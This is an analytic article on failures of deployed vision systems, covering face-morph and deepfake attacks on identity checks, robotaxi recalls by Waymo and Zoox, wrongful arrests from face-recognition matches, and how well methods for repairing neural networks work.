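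Separate morph detectors have improved much since 2020. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4* (Ngan, Grother and colleagues, 2020) found that detectors working from a single photograph generally missed more than 88 per cent of morphs when they wrongly flagged 1 per cent of genuine pictures. NIST reported that by August 2025 the best detectors could catch up to 100 per cent at the same false alarm rate, but only if developers had trained them on pictures from the same morphing software. With unfamiliar software, the detection rate could fall well below 40 per cent.

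Detectors that also have a trusted photograph of the traveller, such as one taken at a border gate, are more consistent. The best caught between 72 and 90 per cent of morphs across different kinds of morphing software. These detectors use face recognition to compare the identities in the two photographs, whereas single-photograph detectors look for traces left by a particular program.

Even a detector that catches 72 per cent of morphs may be awkward to use. Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications a day and one contains a morph (nobody knows the true figure). With a 1 per cent false alarm rate, the detector would flag about 100 honest applicants a day and catch the morph on roughly three days out of four, so about one flag in 140 would be correct. Ngan suggests running detectors in the background for now and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

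Morphs have appeared in real passports. Ngan and Grother cite cases in Slovenia and a 2018 *Spiegel* report about activists who got a photomontage into a passport. The cases officials have detected were found through traditional border and immigration work. The surest remedy is to take the photograph at the passport office, which prevents the applicant from submitting a morph and requires no change to any network.

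### Eyeglasses that change a face's label

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Mahmood Sharif and colleagues showed that an attacker could make the recognition network itself err by wearing eyeglass frames with a printed pattern. They computed the patterns with adversarial optimisation, which researchers later used on stop signs. When one of the male researchers wore a pair, a network labelled him as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88 per cent of images.

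This was an important demonstration that a wearable object could cause the errors that earlier attacks had produced by editing pixels. The test conditions, however, differed from those of a bank fraud. The researchers knew the network's weights and took their pictures indoors. The network could only choose among the ten people it had been trained to recognise, whereas a verification system compares two photographs and can reject the claimed identity. An operator can also ask people to take their glasses off. No publicly known fraud appears to have used the method.

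### From a laboratory attack to a fraud

The Shanghai group needed photographs, an app and control of its own phone, but no knowledge of the network's weights. Attacks with a printed photograph or a morph don't require that knowledge either. By contrast, researchers computed the altered road signs on other models, and most of the signs then failed on commercial cars. An attack that shows the software a convincing picture of the right person doesn't have to exploit the peculiarities of one network, so it is more likely to work on another.

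An attacker who tries repeatedly can get past a detector that has a low error rate in tests. If a detector accepts 1.7 per cent of attacks and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 16 per cent. Attempts usually aren't independent, because a detector that rejects a mask once will probably reject it again, but an attacker can change the mask. Limiting the number of attempts therefore reduces the risk even if the network isn't improved.

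Banks can also check whether the phone has been tampered with, whether the document is genuine and whether one device has been used to apply under several names. Passport offices can compare a new photograph with the applicant's earlier ones, and border officers can check fingerprints if the passport stores them. Each of these checks forces the attacker to defeat something besides face verification. They protect an account best when the attacker is acting without the victim's help.

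A Beijing woman named Li lost 430,000 yuan (about $60,000) in June 2021 after a caller posing as a police officer persuaded her to move her savings to a newly opened account, which scammers soon drained. Li told Caixin that the transfer was supposed to require face recognition (*The Heated Fight Against Facial Recognition Scams*, 2022). It is unclear how the thieves passed the check, and her case does not prove that they used a deepfake.

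In *Face Off* (2024), the security company Group-IB described a Vietnamese victim who scanned their face on a malicious app's instructions, after which criminals withdrew more than $40,000. Group-IB had found other malware in the region that collected face scans and identity documents, and it suspected that criminals used these to make deepfakes that could pass banks' face checks. It had no direct evidence that this malware was used in the Vietnamese theft. If the criminals did make a deepfake from the victim's scan, the victim had given them both the face and the movements that the bank's software would look for.

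## How operators, regulators and courts respond to failures in the field

Banks rarely publish what they change after an impostor gets past a face check. US robotaxi companies have to publish more, because federal law treats a dangerous fault in driving software as a safety defect and requires a public report. In 2025 and 2026, Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, filed such reports after their cars drove past stopped school buses and into floodwater, roadworks and a fire scene. Police face searches have no equivalent reporting system and have changed mostly through lawsuits.

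### How a software recall works

A robotaxi recall is a legal process that rarely requires taking the cars to a garage. It usually begins inside the company, when staff review an incident and a safety committee decides whether the fault is a safety defect. If it is, the company has five working days to file a defect report with NHTSA, which publishes it. The company can restrict where its cars drive at any point, often before the committee has decided, while engineers work on a permanent fix. It then amends the report to describe that fix.

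NHTSA's follow-up on a recall can last for years. In a letter to Waymo about one of its recalls, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the agency asks for eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones. If failures continue, NHTSA can open a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy worked.

NHTSA had not ordered these recalls, and companies tend to call them voluntary, but a company that knows of a safety defect must issue a recall, and the agency can order one if it refuses. In 2025, Zoox told NHTSA that two software faults did not amount to a defect, because the situations that triggered them were unlikely and the consequences minor. It filed a recall anyway "in light of NHTSA's position".

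Each report also gives the estimated percentage of the listed vehicles that have the defect. If a supplier ships one bad batch of brake hoses, the figure might be 2 per cent. In the robotaxi reports it is 100 per cent, because every car runs the same software and could make the same mistake in the same situation, whether or not it has done so. Zoox recalled all 105 of its cars after one of them made one mistake. The number of vehicles in a software recall therefore mostly reflects the size of the fleet, and is a poor guide to how dangerous the fault is or how often it occurs.

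### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The incident happened in San Antonio, Texas, during severe weather, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026).

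The software detected the hazard, so the main failure was in how the car responded. Changing that response would have been a more direct fix than improving the water detector. A better detector might have helped if a more confident detection would have made the car stop, but Waymo hasn't published enough detail to tell.

Waymo restricted its cars the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. Four days later its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The Los Angeles Times says Waymo filed the recall report on 30 April, while NHTSA gives the date as 1 May, the last day the five-day rule allowed. Waymo had no permanent remedy to describe in the report, so NHTSA told it to send an amended version.

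The restriction held for a month, until another empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road during storms on 20 May and the company halted service in five cities, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that the city had flooded before forecasters sent a flash flood advisory, and that such alerts were only one of its inputs. It did not answer when the paper asked how a car would respond to water from a burst main. Restrictions based on weather can't keep cars away from such water, and a car that reaches it still has the original fault.

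### Freeway construction zones

Waymo's second recall of the spring followed freeway incidents in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Its field safety committee began reviewing the incidents on 20 April, the day of the San Antonio flood, which makes this recall easy to confuse with the first. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures.

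On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and entered active roadworks, bringing the total to 13 incidents in 38 days. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The first cause sounds like a perception error. With the second, a car could have identified the roadworks correctly and entered them anyway.

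CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* includes passenger Elliot Slade's account of a ride that month through a construction zone. The car sped up past the signs and lights, and he told his fiancée that they were going to die. Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway for a residential area.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 vehicles. It updated their software from 16 to 29 June. The update was meant to make the cars better at recognising construction zones, give those zones higher priority and slow the cars when they might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help. Waymo says cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, but Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* puts the return in July.

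Incidents continued after the update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's later recall documents list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt. Eleven incidents in 40 days looks similar to the 13 in spring, but the counts alone are not enough to tell whether the update reduced the risk per mile. Waymo had expanded its California service area in August, as Engadget notes, and its cars may well have been covering more freeway miles.

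On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, the DMV acted because three cars had entered a construction zone on 5 November and one had tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles the next day while they were slowing traffic. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the faults. Waymo then also stopped freeway trips in its other markets.

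On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the only remedy so far is to keep the cars off freeways. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision involving a Waymo that had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo had finished the update for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

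### Smoke at a fire scene

Zoox's recall stems from an incident on 20 June 2026, when an empty car encountered heavy smoke that hid firefighters at a scene with no cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator guided it back out, and the firefighters then set up cones.

Zoox searched its records and found no similar event. Its safety committee decided on 7 July to issue a recall. Zoox strengthened its existing measures for keeping cars away from active fires while engineers finished a software update. It released the update to all 105 cars on 15 July, 25 days after the incident. A week before Zoox announced the recall, the head of NHTSA had warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving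 cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

| | Waymo, flooded roads | Waymo, freeway construction | Zoox, heavy smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 3,791 | 3,871 | 105 |
| Incidents in the report | 1 | 13 | 1 |
| What failed | The car detected deep water, slowed and drove on | The car missed the construction zone or gave priority to other hazards | The software may not detect heavy smoke or respond to it |
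| Interim restriction | From 20 April, no driving where and when faster roads were likely to flood | From 19 May, restrictions on freeway driving | In early July, stronger measures to avoid active fires |
| Final remedy | Still in development on 6 May | Software update, 16 to 29 June | Software update, 15 July |

Only one Zoox car had ever made this mistake, so a few months without a repeat would be weak evidence that the update worked. Waymo's school-bus recall is a better test, because the violations were frequent and people outside the company were recording them.

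### Did the school-bus update work?

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then set off again too soon. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that made them move when they were blocking a bus. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and drive off to make room.

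This was a regression, since the cars had behaved correctly before the update. The feature for making way had caused no such trouble until Waymo changed the predictions it relied on, so repairing one part of a driving system can cause failures in other parts that depend on it.

The first known case came on 22 September, and Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. Waymo sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November, outside its normal release schedule. Its safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, after looking at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. By then all 3,067 affected cars had been running the new software for two weeks.

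Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last on 14 November. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then moved while a student was crossing, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo counted only the citations it had traced to this fault, so the figures don't necessarily conflict.

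That November, the Austin district told Waymo that five of its cases had occurred after the company said it had updated the software. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at bus times, and Waymo declined. Some of the five cars may still have been waiting for the update, which did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November. That delay doesn't explain the later incidents. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix was supposedly complete.

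The fault was widespread for about two months before the update, and nearly a year passed between the update and the query. Even an update that cut the monthly rate of incidents by three-quarters would have left more incidents after it than before it. NHTSA's finding is therefore strong evidence that the cars kept passing school buses, but weak evidence that the update did nothing.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a car is cited only if someone catches it. A better measure would be the share of encounters with a stopped school bus in which the car drove on, before and after the update. Waymo could probably calculate this from its driving logs.

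People can also cause the same violation. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that in January 2026 a Waymo stopped behind a school bus, then went ahead after a remote worker mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. HeadTopics is an aggregator, so its account deserves some caution. An update to how cars predict the movements of buses would not prevent that mistake. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* notes that the NTSB opened its own investigation earlier in the year. The NTSB can examine remote staff and company procedures as well as software, but it can only recommend changes, not order a recall.

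### Detroit's rule on arrests

No federal agency can recall a police force's face search software, and no national rule requires forces to report false matches. A force usually buys the software from a vendor, so it can't retrain the network, but it can change which photographs officers submit, the match threshold and what officers may do with a match.

Detroit changed its rules because of the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams. In January 2020, police arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face search had matched a poor-quality frame from the shop's security video to his old driving licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of a photo line-up. He spent about 30 hours in custody. His was the first publicly known wrongful arrest in the United States to follow a false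 face recognition match.

Williams sued with the ACLU's help, and the city settled in June 2024, agreeing to pay $300,000 and adopt new rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face recognition match, or on a match plus a line-up that follows directly from it. Before they put someone found by a face search in a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. The city also agreed to train officers in the technology's risks and to review every case since 2017 in which police had used it to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

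The most valuable part of the Detroit settlement is its ban on line-ups without evidence beyond the match, because a witness who picks out a lookalike adds little. Police in Florida had a match and at least one line-up identification against both Jalil Richardson and Robert Dillon, which Detroit's rule treats as insufficient. But the settlement doesn't protect people outside Detroit, it depends on officers following it, and the software can still return the same wrong names.

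### The Osorio ruling

A court can reach a similar result without a settlement. In November 2026, the court in Osorio's Kentucky lawsuit ruled that police cannot justify an arrest with an uncorroborated face match. Such rulings in civil suits usually come before trial, when a judge must assume that the plaintiff's account is true or read disputed evidence in the plaintiff's favour. A ruling at that stage settles a question of law but does not establish what the police did.

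How much the principle protects people will depend on what counts as corroboration. If a line-up built around the match counts, police could satisfy the rule in cases like Richardson's and still arrest the wrong man. Detroit's settlement explicitly addresses this problem.

### The Rite Aid order

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, treated the pharmacy chain Rite Aid more harshly. According to the FTC's complaint of December 2023, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. Its watchlist held tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality, including some from security cameras and employees' phones. When the system reported a match, staff might follow the customer, search them, tell them to leave or call the police, and after one false match they searched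 an 11-year-old girl.

The FTC said Rite Aid's face recognition system had produced thousands of false matches. Over five days it sent more than 900 alerts for one person on the watchlist, from more than 130 shops across the country. Nobody could have visited all those shops in that time, so counting alerts per person would have exposed the fault without any knowledge of the network. The agency also accused Rite Aid of failing to test the system's accuracy before using it.

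The order barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, rather than correct the algorithms. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said they concerned a pilot programme that it had ended more than three years earlier.

### Comparing the responses

| Response | Speed in these cases | Coverage | What it leaves unfixed |
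|---|---|---|---|
| Operating restriction | The same day for Waymo's flood fault | Conditions that the company can predict or map | The fault itself, which returns if a car meets the hazard anyway |
| Software update | 25 days for Zoox, and six weeks from the Bay Area incidents to Waymo's last updated car | Every car in the fleet | Situations the engineers did not anticipate, and anything the update breaks |
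| Threshold change | Quick, because it needs no new model | Every search through that system | The scores, so fewer false matches mean more missed ones |
| Corroboration rule | Over four years after Williams's arrest | Arrests by police whom the rule binds | The false matches, and officers who ignore the rule |
| Withdrawal | Rite Aid stopped in 2020, after about eight years of use | Every error the system would have made | The problem that the operator bought the system to solve |

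A restriction or withdrawal reduces the number of decisions the software makes, an update is meant to lower its error rate, and a corroboration rule lowers the share of errors that people act on. A company can combine these measures, as Waymo did when it kept its cars off freeways until an update was ready. This is sensible because a restriction can protect people before anyone understands the fault and while engineers work on it.

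The weak point is the decision to lift the restriction. Waymo lifted its restriction twice in 2026, after the Phoenix incidents and after the June update, and each time its cars later entered closed lanes again. The DMV's ban is a stronger safeguard because the company must produce evidence before its cars return, rather than rely on its own judgement that it has fixed the problem.

Restrictions also cost money and drive away customers, which puts pressure on whoever imposed them. A robotaxi trip can take longer and cost more when the car is kept off freeways. British police chiefs reversed their threshold increase under similar pressure.

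Public documents rarely show whether any of these responses changed a network's weights. The field for the defect's cause on NHTSA's form is blank in the reports on all three 2026 recalls in the table above and in the report on the school-bus recall. Waymo promised better recognition of construction zones, which could mean a retrained network, better maps or a lower threshold. Its school-bus remedy seems more like a rule change, since the cars no longer prioritize making way for a bus over staying still. NHTSA asked Tesla much more specific questions about its low-visibility software, and the answers could show what the company changed inside the model, if the agency publishes them.

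## Why severe failures lead to calls for model repair

Robotaxi companies seldom disclose whether an update changed a network's weights. Researchers who work on model repair want to change them, and their papers usually open with an argument like this:

1. Networks already in use make errors that injure people, cost them money or put them in jail.
2. Many of these errors appear only in use, because no training set covers everything that can happen in front of a camera.
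3. Training the whole network again is slow and expensive, and may not fix the errors that caused the trouble.
4. Engineers therefore need a way to correct particular errors in a trained network while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone.

Some errors appear only in use. Cruise expected a collision like the one in San Francisco once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so few test programmes would find it. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020) write in *Few-Shot Guided Mix for DNN Repairing* that engineers usually have only a handful of such failures, and that fixing those few may not help with similar inputs later.

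Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* that retraining takes a lot of computing, that the original training data may be unavailable, and that adjusting every weight indiscriminately can introduce new errors. The strength of these objections depends on who has the network. A robotaxi company presumably has its own data and computers. A police force that licenses face search software usually doesn't have the weights, so it can neither retrain nor repair the network. The objections are strongest for organizations in between, such as a firm that built its product on a downloaded model and never had the training data.

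### The incidents that repair papers cite

Ren and colleagues write that numerous car accidents have occurred since assisted driving began, and that attackers commit financial fraud by deceiving identity checks. Both claims are plausible, and the Shanghai tax fraud is an example of the second. But the works they cite are research papers on DeepTest, a tool for testing driving networks, and FaceNet, a face recognition network, rather than records of accidents or fraud.

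Liang and colleagues mention wrongful arrests and loss of life, citing three news stories. The death occurred in a 2016 Tesla crash, and one of the arrests was of Robert Williams in Detroit. The other arrest followed a Facebook translation that turned "good morning" into "attack them", a case that involved neither driving nor face recognition.

Neither team tested its method on a driving system or a face search. Ren and colleagues used small pictures of ten kinds of objects, and Liang and colleagues used networks designed for aircraft collision avoidance.

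*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025), which compares 16 repair methods, states that in Seattle in 2024, a Tesla in Full Self-Driving mode "caused several crashes and killed a motorcyclist".

### The crash near Seattle

The Washington State Patrol's *Case Summary* records a single collision, at about 3:42 p.m. on 19 April 2024, in stop-and-go traffic on State Route 522 in Snohomish County. A Tesla Model S with FSD (Supervised) switched on hit the motorcycle directly ahead of it and killed the rider, Jeffrey Nissen, who was 28. The "several crashes" may come from *Tesla that killed a motorcyclist near Seattle* (Krisher, 2024), which separately reported that NHTSA had earlier counted 75 crashes and one death with the system in use.

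The driver told a trooper that he had been using Autopilot and looking at his phone when he heard a bang and the car lurched forward. Investigators later found from the car's data recorder that FSD was on. According to MyNorthwest, he had switched it on about two minutes before the crash, and his hands had been off the wheel for over a minute.

Whether a network made an error is disputed. In the press release *Family Sues Tesla After Autopilot Fails to Detect Motorcycle, Killing 28-Year-Old Rider*, the law firm Osborn Machler alleges that the car failed to recognise the stopped motorcycle. According to the patrol's report, as summarised in the CarComplaints.com article *Lawsuit*, the car warned the driver about his hands, detected a possible collision and braked, but the driver pressed the accelerator and overrode the braking.

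If the patrol's account is right, the car had detected the danger, and better detection would probably not have saved Nissen. The driver's memory of the car accelerating fits this account, although a software fault might have felt the same. The law firm has an interest in blaming the software, so data from the car deserve more weight than the firm's press release.

Better monitoring of the driver might have prevented the crash in either case. Four months earlier, Tesla had recalled more than two million vehicles because of a defective system for keeping Autopilot drivers attentive, according to Krisher's earlier report, *Tesla driver said he was using Autopilot and looking at his phone*. The remedy was more warnings, but experts quoted in the report wanted infrared cameras that check where drivers are looking. Consumer Reports had found that drivers could cover the existing cabin camera without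 consequences.

### The repair problem

Let *f* be the trained network and *f*(*x*) the class it assigns to an input *x*. The repair set contains *k* inputs that the network gets wrong, each with its correct label:

*R* = {(*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*xₖ*, *yₖ*)}, where *f*(*xᵢ*) ≠ *yᵢ*

The task is to find a new network *f*′ that gets all of them right,

*f*′(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ* for every *i* from 1 to *k*,

while changing as few outputs as possible on other inputs.

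*PRUNE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which adapts repair to make networks forget training data, gives nearly the same definition. Its formula measures the change on other inputs by subtracting class numbers, so a switch from class 1 to class 9 would count eight times as much as a switch from class 1 to class 2, although the numbers are only labels. Counting the changed outputs avoids this problem.

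Liang and colleagues describe two other ways to measure the change: the distance between the old and new weights, and the difference in accuracy. Both can mislead, because a small change to an influential weight can alter many outputs, and a repair that fixes 20 images and breaks 20 others leaves accuracy unchanged.

For face recognition, each entry in the repair set would be a pair of photographs labelled "different people". In Williams's case, the pair would be the frame from the shop's video and his old driving licence photograph, and the repaired network would have to score them below the threshold. The repair would also change the vectors the network produces for other faces. Vectors from different networks usually can't be compared, so the operator might have to reprocess the whole gallery, which can hold tens of millions of images.

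### Repair rate, regressions and the break-even point

Two measures show how well a repair works on test inputs outside the repair set:

*repair rate r* = inputs wrong before and right after / inputs wrong before

*negative flip rate n* = inputs right before and wrong after / all test inputs

Testing on separate inputs matters because a network could get the whole repair set right by memorising it.

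You et al. give a formula for the repair rate that divides by all test inputs, but their results make sense only as shares of the inputs that were wrong before repair. Their original network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was right 97.90 per cent of the time, which left 2.10 per cent of inputs to fix, yet they report a repair rate of 22.54 per cent for a method called DeepRepair. If that is a share of the wrong inputs, DeepRepair fixed 0.47 per cent of all inputs. It also had a negative flip rate of 0.37 per cent, so accuracy should have risen by 0.10 percentage points to 98.00 per cent, which is close to the reported 98.01 per cent.

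The same arithmetic gives a general rule. If *a* is the accuracy before the repair, the accuracy afterwards is

*a*′ = *a* + *r*(1 − *a*) − *n*

Accuracy therefore rises only if

*r*(1 − *a*) > *n*

The table shows what this means for a repair rate of 15 per cent.

| Accuracy before | Wrong outputs per million | Fixed by the repair | Negative flip rate at which accuracy stops rising |
|---|---|---|---|
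| 90% | 100,000 | 15,000 | 1.5% |
| 99% | 10,000 | 1,500 | 0.15% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 150 | 0.015% |

A more accurate network has fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs that a repair could break, so the repair must cause fewer regressions to be worthwhile. This complicates the case for repair where errors do the most harm, because engineers should be using their most accurate networks there.

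Liang and colleagues give an equivalent formula, but they count regressions as a share *v* of the outputs that were right before, so *n* = *av*. At 99 per cent accuracy, *n* and *v* are almost the same. At 65 per cent, a *v* of 5 per cent gives an *n* of only 3.25 per cent, so readers comparing papers have to check which measure each paper uses.

### When accuracy and harm move in opposite directions

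The break-even rule treats all errors as equally bad. To allow for severity, let *s*₁ be the average harm from an error that the repair fixes, and *s*₂ the average harm from an error that it introduces. Both averages include the chance that someone or something acts on the error. Expected harm falls only if

*r*(1 − *a*)*s*₁ > *n s*₂

Suppose a network gets 100 of 10,000 road images wrong. Missing a pedestrian counts as 1,000 units of harm and mistaking a van for a lorry counts as 1. Engineers have two possible repairs (the numbers are invented):

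| | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Accuracy after | Change in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair A | 10 missed pedestrians | 30 vans mistaken for lorries | 98.80% | −9,970 |
| Repair B | 30 vans mistaken for lorries | 2 missed pedestrians | 99.28% | +1,970 |

The original accuracy was 99 per cent, so a team that judged repairs by accuracy would release B and reject A. That would be a bad mistake, and the team could see this without an exact figure for the harm of missing a pedestrian. Repair A reduces harm if a missed pedestrian is more than three times as bad as a mislabelled van, and repair B increases harm if a missed pedestrian is more than 15 times as bad.

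Real cases are harder to score, because the harm from a wrong label depends on how the rest of the system uses it. Labelling Elaine Herzberg a vehicle was dangerous because Uber's software assumed that vehicles would stay in their lane. Other software might have tracked her across the road whatever label it gave her. Engineers therefore have to test the whole system to find out which labelling errors are severe.

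DistrRep, one of the 16 methods that You et al. compare, is designed to account for the severity of errors. It searches for a separate fix for each kind of misclassification, then combines the fixes according to the risk each misclassification poses. You et al. could use it only on tasks where some classes matter more than others. For one dataset of everyday images, they followed earlier work and gave priority to vehicles.

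### What severe failures demand of a repair

If errors can kill people, a repair has to be quick, unless the operator can restrict the system in the meantime, as Waymo did after the San Antonio flood. But repair isn't always faster than retraining from scratch, because some repair methods themselves retrain the network. One of these took 323 hours on a dataset of small images in tests by You and colleagues.

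A repair also has to work on inputs that are similar but not identical to the known failures, because the next pedestrian in danger will not appear exactly as Herzberg did. Ren and colleagues trained a network further on 1,000 altered images it had misclassified, then tested it on similar images it had also misclassified before this training. It classified only 14 per cent of them correctly. Their own method raised this to 27 per cent. The problem is worse with attackers, who can look for a new mask or sticker that the repair didn't cover when the old one stops working.

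Regressions matter most where an error would be severe, and they can appear outside the part that engineers changed, as Waymo's school-bus fault did.

Engineers also need evidence before they release a repair. If *m* independent test inputs produce no regressions, the largest negative flip rate still consistent with that result at 95 per cent confidence comes from

(1 − *n*)ᵐ = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3 / *m*

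It therefore takes about 2,000 inputs without a regression to show that *n* is below 0.15 per cent. It takes about 300,000 images of pedestrians to show that a repair makes the network miss fewer than one in 100,000 of the pedestrians it used to detect. By the same reasoning, a company would need about 30 million miles without an incident to show that a fault occurs less than once in 10 million miles. Replaying the original crash in simulation is much cheaper, but it tests only that crash and the variations the engineers think to try.

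You et al. cite an interview study in which practitioners gave two reasons for not using repair methods. They doubted that the methods worked, because researchers had tested them on different data under different conditions. They also feared that fixing some errors would damage other properties of the model, such as fairness between groups or resistance to small changes in the input.

### Would different weights have prevented the harm?

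The table applies this question to the main cases described so far.

| Case | Was a network output wrong? | Was there an attacker? | Could changed weights have prevented the harm? | What else could have? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenwood alarm | Yes | No | Yes, if the frame had scored below the threshold | Acting on the cancellation |
| Uber in Tempe | Yes, the label kept changing | No | Possibly | Keeping the tracking history, an attentive operator |
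| Cruise in San Francisco | Uncertain whether a network misjudged the impact | No | Uncertain | A rule to stay put after such a crash |
| Tesla in poor visibility, 2023 | Uncertain | No | Uncertain | An earlier warning, another kind of sensor |
| Tesla near Seattle, 2024 | Disputed | No | Uncertain | Better driver monitoring |
| Waymo and school buses | Probably | No | Possibly | A rule to stay stopped |
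| Waymo on a flooded road | Probably not, as the car detected the water | No | Probably not | A rule to stop, an earlier restriction |
| Waymo in construction zones | Uncertain | No | Possibly | Keeping off freeways |
| Zoox in smoke | Uncertain | No | Possibly | Keeping away from active fires |
| Arrests of Williams, Richardson and Dillon | Yes for Williams and Dillon, probably for Richardson | No | Only in part | Requiring evidence independent of the match |
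| Arrest of Angela Lipps | Uncertain, as the fake card may have shown her own picture | A thief used the card, but not to deceive the search | Uncertain | Checking where she was at the time |
| Rite Aid | Yes, thousands of times | No | In part | Better photographs, counting alerts per person |
| Shanghai tax fraud | Liveness detection yes, matching perhaps not | Yes | Uncertain | Detecting the altered phone |

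Many of the uncertain entries may remain uncertain, because companies rarely publish what their networks detected. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that Tesla settled a lawsuit over the fatal 2023 crash that led to NHTSA's investigation. A trial might have revealed evidence about the software. Without one, the public depends more on what NHTSA releases.

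Changing the model's weights would have been enough to prevent the police response at Kenwood, because the police would not have come without an alert. The flooded road is a much weaker case for repair, because Waymo's car had detected the water and failed mainly in how it responded.

Changing the weights would not have fixed the problem behind the arrests either. Suppose the vendor had repaired its network so that Robert Dillon's photograph no longer matched the man in the McDonald's. If the culprit's photograph wasn't in the gallery and the search simply returned the highest-scoring faces, another lookalike would have come out on top, and police could have built a line-up around him instead. A rule requiring independent evidence could have protected both men.

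Even a "yes" in the table assumes that someone repaired the network before anyone was harmed, but engineers can add a failure to a repair set only once they know about it. Zoox knew of no earlier incident like the one in the smoke, though the Phoenix incidents had warned Waymo before its cars entered roadworks in the Bay Area. In face searches, even a known failure may not help much, because a repair that lets the network tell Williams from one shoplifter won't necessarily let it tell Dillon from a man in a restaurant.

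Supporters of repair can fairly reply that the other remedies fail too. The principal at Kenwood missed or overrode a cancellation, and the operator in Tempe was watching television. If a network makes fewer severe errors, people and rules have fewer to catch. This matters most in driving, where usually nobody reviews an output before the car acts on it. The argument is a good reason to improve the network or the data it receives, but it supports full retraining or an extra sensor just as well if either would prevent more of the severe errors.

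## Repair by retraining and by changing selected weights

The most direct way to repair a network is to train it further on the inputs it got wrong, but if there are only a few, it may just memorise them. Some repair methods therefore generate a much larger set of training examples from the collected failures. Others search for better values for only a few of the weights, which makes the network less able to memorise the failures and should disturb less of what it already does well.

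### Training on more examples of the same failure

FSGMix, the method that Ren and colleagues proposed, creates new training pictures by altering existing ones. It has seven operations to choose from: automatic contrast, rotation, solarising (which inverts the brightest pixels) and the four ways of combining these. The failures determine how it mixes them:

1. For each failing image *I* with correct label *y*, a program looks for the mixture of operations that would make the network label the image correctly. With *Oᵢ*(*I*) as the result of operation *i* and *wᵢ* as its share of the mixture, it minimises *J*( *f*(*w*₁*O*₁(*I*) + … + *w*₇*O*₇(*I*)), *y* ). The network's own weights stay fixed.
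2. The program fits a probability distribution to the mixtures it found.
3. For every training image, it draws two mixtures from that distribution and makes two altered copies, *I*′ and *I*″.
4. It trains the network to minimise *J*( *f*(*I*), *y* ) + *λ*·*JS*( *f*(*I*), *f*(*I*′), *f*(*I*″) ). The term *JS* measures how far the three outputs differ and is zero when they agree.

It isn't obvious why this should work, because step 1 finds alterations that make a failing picture readable again, while step 3 applies them to pictures that were mostly fine already. Ren and colleagues offer only an intuitive justification.

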